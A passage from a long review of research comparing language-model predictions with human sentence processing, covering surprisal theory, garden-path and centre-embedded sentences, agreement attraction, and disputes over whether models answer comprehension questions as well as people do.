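To test the role of short-term memory, Oh and Linzen propose texts in which readers have to recall a list or a character's name after varying amounts of text. If people and models differ because people forget, the benefit of an earlier mention should fade with distance in people but not in Transformers.

Models trained on 100 million words or fewer could also help explain the reversal. They have learned relatively few facts, but their predictions can still be more complex than those of an n-gram model. If they continued to match reading times as their predictions became more complex, the reversal would have more to do with knowledge than with complexity. Oh and Linzen say that nobody yet knows whether training on so little text removes the models' excess memory.

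### Does surprisal theory predict anything?

Researchers have responded to the reversal by looking for a language model that fits reading times better, such as one that is smaller, is trained less, retains less of the context or is cut off at an earlier layer. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, July 2026) argues that this search makes surprisal theory empty. The theory holds that a word's difficulty rises linearly with its surprisal under some language model. Cotterell proves that, under mild conditions, a model that fits this relationship exists for any pattern of difficulty.

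The construction is simple. Let d be the difficulty of a word w in context c. Using base 2, define the model's probabilities as

q(w | c) = 2^(−d(w | c)) / Z(c)

Dividing by Z(c), the sum of 2^(−d) over all possible next words, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm gives a surprisal of d(w | c) + log₂ Z(c). Surprisal and difficulty therefore differ only by log₂ Z(c), which is the same for every word in that context.

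Suppose only three words can come next, with difficulties of 3, 4 and 4. The formula gives 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to 1/4. Dividing by 1/4 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits. Each difficulty is the surprisal plus 2. Any other three difficulties would also equal the surprisals plus some constant, even if the most natural continuation were the hardest to read. The proof also requires that the constructed model's sentences eventually end, which holds if the difficulty of finishing a sentence has an upper limit.

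Cotterell thinks the theory used to avoid this problem by tacitly assuming that the right language model is the one that best describes ordinary text. Researchers can estimate that model without looking at reading times, and the assumption leads to the risky prediction that a model that predicts text better should also predict reading times better. The finding that better language models predict reading times less well contradicts this. Inner layers that fit reading times well don't remove the contradiction, because they aren't the best description of the text.

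Cotterell considers two replies. The first is that readers do try to match the statistics of their language but have limited memory and time. He accepts this, provided researchers use other evidence about memory to specify the limits in advance. Otherwise they can explain any result by inventing a suitable limit afterwards. The second is that no theory is testable without extra assumptions. Newton's second law, for example, predicts little until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell answers that physicists specify the forces first and then test them on new cases. Astronomers explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by positing another planet, and found Neptune. They tried to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they posited, Vulcan, doesn't exist. He thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like the search for Vulcan.

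No direct reply to Cotterell seems to have appeared yet, but Yoshida and colleagues had already raised the problem in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026). They trained models on reading times until the models' surprisal reproduced the difficulty of garden-path sentences, which ordinary models underestimate. To make the theory testable, they suggest that researchers could restrict which probabilities count, for example by requiring that frequency affect them. Or researchers could claim that the brain represents the competing sentence structures and their probabilities, and look for evidence.

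The mathematical point is correct, but it applies to the theory when no particular language model is specified. Anyone who chooses GPT-2 before looking at the data makes a claim that could turn out to be false, and an earlier study of Chinese did find no benefit from surprisal. Cotterell acknowledges that using one model for all readers is a real restriction, but he sets it aside in his argument. The results for the Chinese novel suggest that, in some cases, models that predict text better still predict reading times better.

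His objection does affect what a better fit can show. Oh and Linzen want to give models a more human-like memory. A better fit would be evidence about how people read if they chose the memory's limits from memory experiments and then tested the model on new reading times, but not if they adjusted the limits until the model fit the reading times.

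## Can word prediction explain why some sentences are hard to read?

According to surprisal theory, hard sentences are difficult for the same reason as unexpected words in a newspaper article, but to a greater degree. If so, researchers should be able to measure how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time in ordinary sentences, then use that rate to predict accurately how much readers slow down on hard ones. Natural texts contain too few very hard sentences to test this.

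### Three kinds of hard sentence

"The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial" is a garden-path sentence. Most readers first assume that the suspect sent a file to someone. When they reach "deserves", they have to work out that someone sent the file to the suspect instead. Adding "who was" before "sent" prevents this misreading. Surprisal theory predicts a slowdown at "deserves" because readers who think they already have the main verb don't expect another one.

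Two other types are easier. "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation" lacks a comma after "changed", and "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation" lacks "that". In experiments, people slow down most on sentences like the one with "sent" and least on those like the one with "showed".

Object relative clauses are harder to read than subject relative clauses. In "the bus driver who the kids followed", the driver is the object of "followed", while in "the bus driver who followed the kids" he is its subject. Surprisal theory predicts difficulty at "the kids", where the rarer structure becomes apparent. It also predicts that "followed" should be easy, because readers already expect a verb by then. In self-paced reading, however, people slow down at the verb too. Memory-based theories attribute this to readers having to retrieve "the bus driver" after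 other words have intervened.

The third kind is double centre-embedding, as in "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." The clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. A reader with a perfect memory would expect three verbs, so the third would not be surprising. Surprisal can explain the difficulty only if readers have lost track of the verbs still to come.

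### From the right direction to the wrong size

Language models have higher surprisal where people slow down in garden-path sentences. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) found this in all four neural models it tested, for garden-path sentences caused by a missing comma.

In 2021, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen tested whether word prediction could also explain the size of the slowdown, introducing the method that most later studies use. They fitted the usual regression to ordinary sentences, then used it to predict the extra reading time in garden-path sentences. The predictions were much too small.

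Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. In sentences like the one with "sent", people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the critical verb and the two words after it. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher than in the control sentences. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted slowdown is 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times smaller than the one measured.

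Self-paced reading can't show what readers are doing during such a pause. They may be slow to recognise the word, or they may be trying to work out where they went wrong. They can't look back, because the earlier words have disappeared from the screen.

### Reading on and going back

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to separate these possibilities. They analysed data from 368 English speakers, after excluding 56 others for poor comprehension or too much blinking. Participants read the same hard sentences as in the 2024 study, mixed with 40 ordinary ones.

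The researchers divided the data by where the eyes went after first leaving a word. If the eyes moved on to the right, the researchers measured the time spent on the word before leaving it. If the eyes moved back to an earlier word, which is called a regression, the researchers measured go-past time, which includes any rereading. They also counted how often regressions occurred.

They used 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models including GPT-2, the saved copies of Pythia, older LSTM networks, and Mamba, a newer design that compresses earlier text instead of keeping all of it available. For each set, they fitted regressions to the ordinary sentences and tested them on the hard ones. The table shows the increase from the control sentences to the garden-path sentences, averaged over the three types. The predictions shown are the largest from the models that best fitted the ordinary sentences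 in each family.

| | Critical word, observed | Critical word, predicted | Next word, observed | Next word, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time before moving on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Frequency of regressions | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time after a regression | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the slowdown fairly well when people read on, but almost none of the extra time when they went back. Even before their eyes moved back, people spent 51 milliseconds longer on the word than in the control sentences, while surprisal predicted a difference of 6 milliseconds.

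The match in the first row is less exact than it looks. The 95% interval for the 17 milliseconds runs from 6 to 27, so many other predictions would also have fit. In the sentences with "sent", the word after the critical verb took 33 milliseconds longer, three times as much as GPT-2 predicted. The measure also leaves out every trial in which readers went back, which probably removes most of the trials where they were badly confused. The remaining trials may look like ordinary reading because those readers had no unusual difficulty.

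This supports Timkey and colleagues' main point that garden-path sentences cause great difficulty only on some trials. An average over all trials would hide this variation.

People were 109% more likely to look back from "the" in object relatives than in subject relatives, and 154% more likely to look back from "kids". The largest increases the models predicted were 36% and 24%. At "followed", people were slightly less likely to look back in object relatives. The eye movements therefore show difficulty where surprisal theory predicts it, but much more than the models predict.

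### How much surprisal would it take?

Timkey and colleagues also calculated how surprising a word would have to be to cause this much rereading. They took the highest plausible rate for go-past time, 12.4 milliseconds per bit. For the slowdown they used 419 milliseconds, a cautious lower limit on the effect at the word after the critical verb:

419 ms ÷ 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

To account for the lower limit of the slowdown, the critical word would need 34 bits more surprisal in the garden-path sentence than in the control, making it about 17 billion times less probable. The article elsewhere gives the lower limit as 441 milliseconds, which would require about 36 bits. The observed average of 584 milliseconds would require 47 bits. In the model with the highest rate, no word in any of the experimental sentences had a surprisal above 25 bits. If a word with 25 bits of surprisal were completely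 certain in the control sentence, the difference would add only 310 milliseconds.

Surprisal underpredicts how long people take to read garden-path sentences, even if each extra bit adds more reading time as words become more surprising. The researchers compared garden-path and ordinary sentences at words to which GPT-2 gave similar surprisal. After words of 12 to 15 bits, average go-past time was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. A steeper curve could raise the prediction to 1,840, but it would raise it for the ordinary sentences too, so no function in which reading time always increases with surprisal can fit both. Differences in word length and frequency didn't explain the gap.

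However, this argument depends on GPT-2's probabilities being close to people's. If people find "deserves" far less probable than GPT-2 does, the two sets of words aren't really matched. Several studies have therefore tried to make the models' predictions more like people's.

### Less memory and more syntax

Larger models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, so using a stronger model would make the problem worse, as it does with natural texts. Timkey and colleagues also tested models that randomly lose some of the earlier words, but these were no better at predicting rereading.

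Explicit syntax didn't help much either. The researchers tested recurrent neural network grammars, which learn from sentences annotated with their structure and predict words and structure together. These models predicted about as much difficulty for garden-path sentences as the other models did.

One reason may be that surprisal combines how unlikely the right structure seemed with how unlikely the word was within that structure. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 15/16 to the wrong structure and 1/16 to the right one. The next word is impossible under the wrong structure and has a probability of 1/8 under the right one. Its overall probability is 1/128, so its surprisal is 7 bits. Four of those bits come from switching structures, and the other three from not knowing which word would come next within the right structure. A rare noun could also have a surprisal of 7 bits without making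 the reader switch structures.

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measured only how much each new word changes beliefs about a sentence's structure. They trained a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, to assign probabilities to the possible structures of the whole sentence from only the words seen so far, and compared these probabilities before and after each new word. Giving more weight to the most likely structures brought the measure's predictions closer to people's reading times.

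Of the measures tested, only this one put the three garden-path types in the right order of difficulty. Ordinary surprisal predicted that the hardest type would be about as easy as the easiest. But the slowdowns this measure predicted were still too small, and it was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences within a type were harder. The result may also depend on the notation used for sentence structure, because early tests with another common notation often gave the wrong pattern.

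### Fewer parses at once

People may also consider fewer sentence structures, or parses, at a time than a language model implicitly does. If readers have already dropped the right parse when they reach "deserves", the word should surprise them more.

*Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) proves that this can enlarge garden-path effects. In one of the paper's simulations, the preferred parse has a probability of 0.8, and a word has a probability of 0.004 under that parse and 0.5 under the other. A reader who keeps both parses in mind gives the word a probability of 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.1, which is a surprisal of 3.3 bits.

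Now suppose each reader keeps only one parse, chosen with those same odds. The word's surprisal is then about 8 bits for 80% of readers and 1 bit for the other 20%. The average is 6.6 bits, twice as high as when every reader keeps both parses, although the word's average probability is the same.

The theory also predicts that a longer ambiguous stretch makes the critical word harder to read, since each extra word is another chance to lose the right parse. Maina-Kilaas and Levy provide proofs and simulations, but they don't fit the theory to reading times.

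In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested the idea against the self-paced reading times from 2024. They trained neural network grammars on up to 100 million words and varied the number of parses the models could keep at each word from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest with roughly 2 to 10 parses. They were smallest with a single parse, because the models then parsed even the control sentences badly.

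At every setting, the predicted slowdowns were far smaller than the human ones. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen then removed every parse with the right interpretation, leaving the model with only wrong ones, but the predicted slowdowns were still far too small. Keeping fewer parses also worsened the fit to ordinary sentences, which counts against the idea that people have one fixed limit on how many parses they keep.

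The models' surprisal was too low even under the wrong parse because they give some probability to ungrammatical continuations. A stricter parser could treat "deserves" as impossible under that parse. The word's surprisal would then be infinite for a reader who had kept only that parse, and the theory would wrongly predict an infinite reading time. To avoid this, it would need an account of what the reader does next. The obvious answer is that the reader goes back and repairs the sentence, but surprisal theory was supposed to make a separate repair process unnecessary.

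### Training a model on the slowdowns

The best evidence that surprisal alone could still explain garden-path effects comes from Yoshida and colleagues' *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, which trained GPT-2 on people's reading times. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the slowdown at the word after the critical verb, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it predicted 73% to 83%, on test sentences with ambiguous verbs that it had not seen in this training.

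After training on only one type of garden-path sentence, the model also predicted larger slowdowns for the other two, so it hadn't just memorised where people pause. Its fit to ordinary texts improved too, but it became worse at predicting text, and its accuracy on BLiMP fell from 82% to 80%.

The same training worked much less well for object relatives. At the verb, where surprisal theory predicts no extra difficulty, even the best model captured only 22% of the human slowdown, and its fit to ordinary texts usually got worse. The method therefore can't reproduce every pattern of reading times, at least with this amount of data.

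These results show that the failure of existing models doesn't refute surprisal theory. They are weaker evidence that the theory is right, because Cotterell's objection to fitting models to reading times applies here too. Self-paced reading times also mix the two kinds of trial that eye tracking separates. A good next test would be whether the retrained models predict when readers go back and for how long, without overestimating the slowdown when they read on.

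For now, the eye movements fit better with two processes than with one. In E-Z Reader, an established model of eye movements, recognising words moves the eyes forward, and fitting them into the sentence affects the eyes only when it fails. Surprisal could account for the first process and some kind of repair for the second. Timkey and colleagues leave open what triggers the repair. It might start when readers notice that two interpretations conflict, fail to retrieve the right word from memory, or have no possible parse left.

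### The distance between a subject and its verb

Memory-based theories predict that a verb is harder to read when its subject is further back. *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-paced reading times from 475 people. The sentences kept the same subject and main verb but varied what came between them. The table shows reading times at the main verb, using "The violinist … leaves the stage" as the example. The last column gives the largest slowdown that any of four language models predicted, based on how surprisal affects reading times in the Natural Stories corpus.

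| Between "violinist" and "leaves" | Reading time | Slowdown | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 490 ms | | |
| in the large orchestra | 512 ms | 22 ms | 1.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 539 ms | 49 ms | 0.0 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 583 ms | 93 ms | 2.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 504 ms | 14 ms | −0.2 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 553 ms | 63 ms | 1.7 ms |

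The second, third and fourth rows all have four words in between, so distance alone can't explain the differences. The type of clause matters too, and the object relative is the hardest. In neural models, surprisal at the main verb increased in the same order, but the predicted differences in reading time were tiny.

The largest predictions all came from an n-gram model that uses only the last few word pieces. It can't use "violinist" to predict "leaves", so the distance between the two words can't explain its small successes. If the researchers used the uncorrected Natural Stories times, their rates per bit may be wrong, and so may the exact predictions. But no likely correction would raise a prediction of 2 milliseconds to 93.

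Oddly, people read the main verb faster after two embedded clauses than after one. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that the first clause prepares readers for the second. Readers may also speed up towards the end of a sentence, or they may have given up on understanding it. The dataset can't settle this because it records only each person's overall comprehension score, not their answers about individual sentences.

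Some researchers look for a measure of memory load in parts of the model other than its word predictions. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier work by Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis on attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the earlier words. Attention entropy predicts the difficulty at the verb of an object relative clause, and GPT-2's surprisal predicts the difficulty at the noun phrase before the verb, but neither predicts both.

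### The verb that nobody misses

Leaving out a verb can make a double centre-embedding seem better. "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" is ungrammatical because it has three subjects but only two verbs, yet many readers don't notice. According to *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026), people find such sentences about as acceptable as the complete versions. Janet Fodor first noticed this missing-verb illusion, and Lyn Frazier reported it in 1985.

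The same article describes imperfect memory as the best current explanation. On this account, prediction does explain the difficulty, but readers predict the next word from what they remember of the sentence, and by the end they have forgotten that one of the nouns still needs a verb.

A language model that keeps track of all three nouns should not show the illusion. After "had hired met", it should assign a high probability to another verb and a low probability to "Jack". In *The Missing-VP/NP Illusion Through the Lens of Language Models*, Miao He and Stefan Frank tested several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters in English. They found that "Jack" had a higher surprisal in the ungrammatical sentence than in the grammatical one, which is the opposite of the illusion. Small LSTM networks trained on 1 to 10 million tokens did show the illusion.

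Experience with a language also seems to affect what readers forget, so memory alone doesn't explain the missing-verb illusion. German and Dutch speakers usually don't show the illusion. Their languages put verbs at the end of subordinate clauses, so they may have more practice with several verbs in a row. The LSTMs trained on German and Dutch also lost the illusion with more training text. In Chinese, people overlook a missing noun phrase instead of a missing verb, and both the LSTMs and the large models reproduced this effect. Randomly removing words from a model's context in the same way for every language would not account for these differences.

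### Verbs that agree with the wrong noun

People also overlook some agreement errors. "The key to the cabinets were rusty" is as ungrammatical as "The key to the cabinet were rusty", but people read "were" faster in the first sentence. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. The usual explanation is that when people read "were", they search their memory for a plural noun and sometimes find "cabinets".

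Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, compared the predictions of eleven base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, to reading times from 2009. The human readers had shown attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong. All the models reproduced this effect in sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", where the plural "posters" lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits on average. Most of the models also predicted some attraction with plural subjects, which the readers had not shown.

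The agreement between models and people did not hold for object relatives such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where no model reproduced the whole human pattern. People showed the same pattern as before. Most models again gave the wrong verb a lower surprisal when the other noun was plural, but they also predicted effects that people don't show, and the predictions differed between model families.

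The models may have learned attraction from writers' mistakes. People write things like "the key to the cabinets are", so a model trained on their text could predict the error without having a memory that works like a person's. If such mistakes are rarer inside object relatives, that would also explain why the models do worse there. Von der Malsburg and Padó didn't examine the training text, so the idea still needs testing.

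## Do models and people answer questions about a sentence in the same way?

Kiel Christianson and colleagues reported in 2001 that many people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" then answer yes to the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence means only that the man was hunting and that the deer ran, so these readers seem to keep part of their first interpretation even after "ran" has ruled it out.

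Reading times can't show whether a reader understood the sentence. They show that readers have trouble at "ran", but a reader who slows down there may still recover the right meaning, and one who reads straight on may have misunderstood without noticing. A model's surprisal at "ran" has the same limitation, because it measures how unexpected the word was, not what the model would say the sentence means. A comprehension question tests the final interpretation, but the answer also depends on memory, attention and what the reader thinks the questioner wants to know. Much of the disagreement below comes from these other factors.

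### Was Mary kissed?

The main dispute is over questions about statements that look much simpler. Critics had objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests an unusual skill. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) therefore asked about meaning in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. One item states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes. They put such questions to 400 people and seven models, including GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2, and asked each model every question three times.

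People answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The models as a group did no better than chance, although GPT-4 reached 83%, and Falcon and Llama 2 each reached 66%. The models were also inconsistent when asked the same question three times. Even Falcon, the most consistent, gave the same answer every time to only 83% of the questions. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models don't understand language as people do, perhaps because they have no proper mechanism for combining grammar and meaning.

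An average over seven models is not very informative, since it depends on which models are included. The comparison with people is the more serious claim, and Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) challenged it in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. The same four researchers published a revised version as Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*. Two of them, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, had also written the letter that defended models in the grammaticality dispute. The four researchers gave the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and the question on one page, while the other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

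| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 (reasoning models) | 100% |
| People, original study | 90% |
| People, able to reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| People, unable to reread | 73.0% |

The GPT-4 and Falcon scores are for one-word answers in the original study. Whether people beat GPT-4 depends on whether they can reread, but the two reasoning models beat people either way.

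It isn't clear why the new participants did worse than the original ones even when they could reread. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the original 90% includes answers to two trivial check questions, such as whether a red door is red. These made up 5% of the trials, so even if everyone got them right, leaving them out would only lower the score to about 89.5%.

Some of the questions can be read in more than one way. One item begins "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary", adds that Mary kissed Cleo too, and then asks, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no, because the text never mentions anyone kissing Mary. But people often return a kiss, and the phrase "in this context" makes it natural to imagine the scene. Questions about kissing, hugging or greeting make up 40% of the total. In both new groups and in the original data, people made more mistakes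 on these questions than on the others, and so did Bard and Gemini. Dentella and colleagues had noted that some people might take "kiss" to be mutual.

This excuses only some of the models' mistakes. For instance, Mixtral answered that Mary was kissed, partly on the grounds that she "might have witnessed or joined the act" when Cleo kissed Alice, and few people would reason that way.

Llama 2 gave the right answer only 66% of the time in the original study. But when Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each question, the expected answer was more probable for every item, though by a smaller margin for questions about actions such as kissing. A model should usually give the answer it assigns the higher probability, so the two studies must have prompted Llama 2 differently. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that the original study left earlier questions and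 answers in the conversation. If so, a model might treat a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

### Who decides what is correct?

The original study also let the models answer at length, and its coders marked those answers right or wrong. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to check all 840 answers. They overruled the coders when at least 80% of the people who checked an answer disagreed with its mark. This changed 191 marks from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the models' accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

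Some of the original marks were mistakes. The coders marked Falcon wrong for saying that Molly laughed at Andrew, even though the text said so. In another case, the statement was "Molly saw Mary hugging John and Molly was hugged by Mary", and the question was whether Molly hugged John. Mixtral replied that there wasn't enough information, but the expected answer was no. Strictly speaking, Mixtral was right. A cooperative reader would say no, assuming that the text would have mentioned such a hug. To match the answer key, readers must make that inference but not infer that someone returned Mary's kiss.

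The recount has its own weakness, because the people checking the answers had to solve the same puzzles that people get wrong 15% to 27% of the time. For about 38% of the answers, fewer than 80% of the checkers agreed on whether the answer was right.

The 2024 article opened with sentences whose grammaticality GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had mostly misjudged. Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven of these sentences from 1 (completely ungrammatical) to 7 (completely grammatical).

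| Sentence | Verdict in the 2024 article | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs | grammatical | 2.08 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms | grammatical | 2.19 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack | grammatical | 1.44 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack | ungrammatical | 1.71 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria | ungrammatical | 3.76 |
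| The key to the drawers are on the table | ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have | ungrammatical | 4.85 |

The researchers count six disagreements out of seven by treating any rating above 3.5 as "grammatical". But the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. With that cutoff, the village sentence counts as ungrammatical and five disagreements remain, which is still a lot. Ordinary speakers can't show that the linguists are wrong, since grammaticality is a matter of theory, but a model can disagree with the linguists and still agree with ordinary speakers.

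A model's judgment also depends on the role it is told to take. Rakshit and colleagues gave GPT-4o new sentences of the same kinds. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when the prompt only asked for a rating, and at 0.89 when the prompt told it to answer as a "usage-based linguist". When told to answer as an expert in generative syntax, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each agreed with the verdicts in the 2024 article on five of the seven sentences. Seven sentences are too few for precise correlations, but the difference between prompts is large.

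Dentella and colleagues don't seem to have answered this criticism directly. A later paper from the group, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), states in its full title that larger models "still do not comprehend language on a par with humans". It argues that models should recognise ungrammatical sentences more easily than children do, because their training text includes mistakes, but that some models still fail. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT-3.5's account of its own training, which is a poor source because chatbots can easily be wrong about how they were trained.

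### Seven kinds of hard sentence

In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant chose sentences because people find them hard. They tested 31 models from five families and collected 5,380 answers from people, each of whom read only one test sentence. Every hard sentence had an easier counterpart, which for the hunting sentence was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."

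The table gives an example of each kind. The first four are garden-path sentences. In the second, "the complex" is a group of buildings and "houses" is a verb. OpenAI's reasoning models don't let users switch reasoning off, so the middle columns show GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The last column shows how many percentage points it gained at high effort.

| Hard sentence | Question and correct answer | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, easier version | Gain at high effort |
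|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | +55 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | Are there complex houses? No | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | +36 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | +47 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | Did the chef hire someone? No | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | +29 |
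| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28.0% | 83% | 94% | −1 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32.3% | 98% | 95% | 0 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | −1 |

People averaged 28.3% on the hard sentences. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other three kinds.

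The best-known depth-charge sentence is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." It literally means that every head injury can be ignored, however trivial, just as "No mountain is too high to be climbed" means that every mountain can be climbed, however high. But as *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) notes, people overwhelmingly take the head injury sentence to mean the opposite. The negatives are hard to combine, and the literal meaning is absurd. One explanation, which Yuhan Zhang, Rachel Ryskin and Edward Gibson explored in 2023, is that readers assume the writer meant something sensible and made a slip.

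GPT-5 mostly gave the literal answer, while GPT-4o, much like people, did so only 32% of the time. GPT-5 is better at the logic, but anyone who writes this sentence almost certainly means that head injuries are serious, so GPT-4o's usual answer, though logically wrong, is closer to what the writer meant.

The banker sentence tests similarity-based interference. Readers have more trouble keeping two people apart in memory when the sentence describes both the same way, here by occupation. In the easier version, "you" replaces "the barber". The strongest models had no trouble with either version.

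GPT-5's 98% on double centre-embedding doesn't show that it can parse the whole sentence, because the question is always about the innermost clause. In the example, that clause is "the student liked", whose words are adjacent, so a model can answer without working out who called or who sat. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests such sentences more thoroughly, with 9,720 questions about 360 sentences that have up to six levels of embedding. All six models became less accurate as the embedding got deeper, and their accuracy fell faster on implausible sentences. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences eventually exceeded 25 points, which suggests that the models were relying on what usually happens. People showed no such trend, as plausibility helped them at some depths and hindered them at others.

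Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that centre-embedding and interference mainly strain working memory, which models have more of than people. They suggest that a garden path instead requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation, which models may do no better than people.

### Did the man hunt the deer?

GPT-5 did slightly worse on the easier version of the hunting sentences than on the hard one, so the garden path can't explain its errors. The same is largely true of people, who got only 19.1% right on the easier version. The problem is the answer key, because neither version says what the man was hunting, and the deer is the obvious candidate. Another test sentence is "While the lion attacked the baboon screamed in terror". With or without a comma after "attacked", most of us would conclude that the lion attacked the baboon, though the text doesn't strictly entail either "yes" or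 "no".

The policeman sentences have a similar problem, since someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights. GPT-5 got only 53% of the easier versions right. The other two kinds of garden path are more reliable tests. GPT-5 scored 35 points lower on sentences like the one about the complex than on their easier versions, and 33 points lower on sentences like the one about the chef.

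Across all four kinds, GPT-5 averaged about 65% on the easier versions, so the garden paths themselves lowered its score by about 18 points. This is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than its score of 46.8% suggests.

The scores also partly reflect a model's tendency to answer yes. In the examples above, "no" is the correct answer to every yes/no question except the one about head injuries. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, scored between 30% and 35% on the four kinds of garden path and on interference, but 80% on the depth-charge sentences, almost as high as GPT-5. It probably scored well on the depth-charge sentences because it tends to answer yes, not because it worked through the negatives.

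A better control is to add a comma after "hunted". This removes the garden path and keeps every word, so the reader can still infer that the man hunted the deer. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, made this comparison with open models, which answered "yes" much more often without the comma. The effect was stronger when the ambiguous part of the sentence was longer, as it is in people. So models do keep some of the wrong interpretation.

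The wrong interpretation also affects what models write next. After reading the hunting sentence, a model continuing "While the nurse washed" is more likely to add an object, such as "the baby". This effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really is the object of "hunted". Ding traced it to the model's internal representation of "the deer", which the model computes before it reaches "ran" and doesn't revise afterwards. When Ding replaced this representation with the one from the version with a comma, almost all of the effect disappeared in the two largest models tested (32 and 70 billion parameters).

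This fits the conjecture that models have trouble discarding an interpretation, but it doesn't explain their answers to questions. The sentences that most affected a model's later writing were not the ones that led to the most wrong answers, even though both measures were reliable. A study that asks questions may therefore reach a different conclusion about a model than one that measures effects on its later writing.

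### What reasoning changes

At high effort, GPT-5's average over all seven structures rose from 65.6% to 88.9%. Nearly all of the improvement was on garden paths, because GPT-5 had little room to improve on centre-embedding and interference and didn't improve on depth-charge sentences. o3 improved by 8 points and o4-mini by 2. Switching reasoning on lowered the smallest Qwen model's average by 26 points and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's by 11.

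GPT-5 improved most, by 55 points, on the hunting sentences, where "yes" is a reasonable answer. Reasoning may have led it to check the literal meaning of the text and set aside the obvious inference. This is useful for exams and contracts, but it doesn't make the model's answers more like an ordinary reader's.

More able models can also stop showing the human pattern. Amouyal and colleagues found that the weakest models did badly on both the hard and the easier sentences, while the strongest often did well on both. Only models in between consistently found the hard version harder, as people do. This resembles the finding that reading times match mid-sized models best, although the right size varied between sentence structures.

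Larger models were more like people in one respect, the order of difficulty of the seven structures. The closest match was o4-mini, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. That figure is uncertain because it is the best of 31 models on only seven structures. The human order is also partly uncertain, because people's scores for depth-charge sentences and for sentences like the policeman one differ by less than two points. A second experiment could easily reverse their order.

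### Matching the conditions

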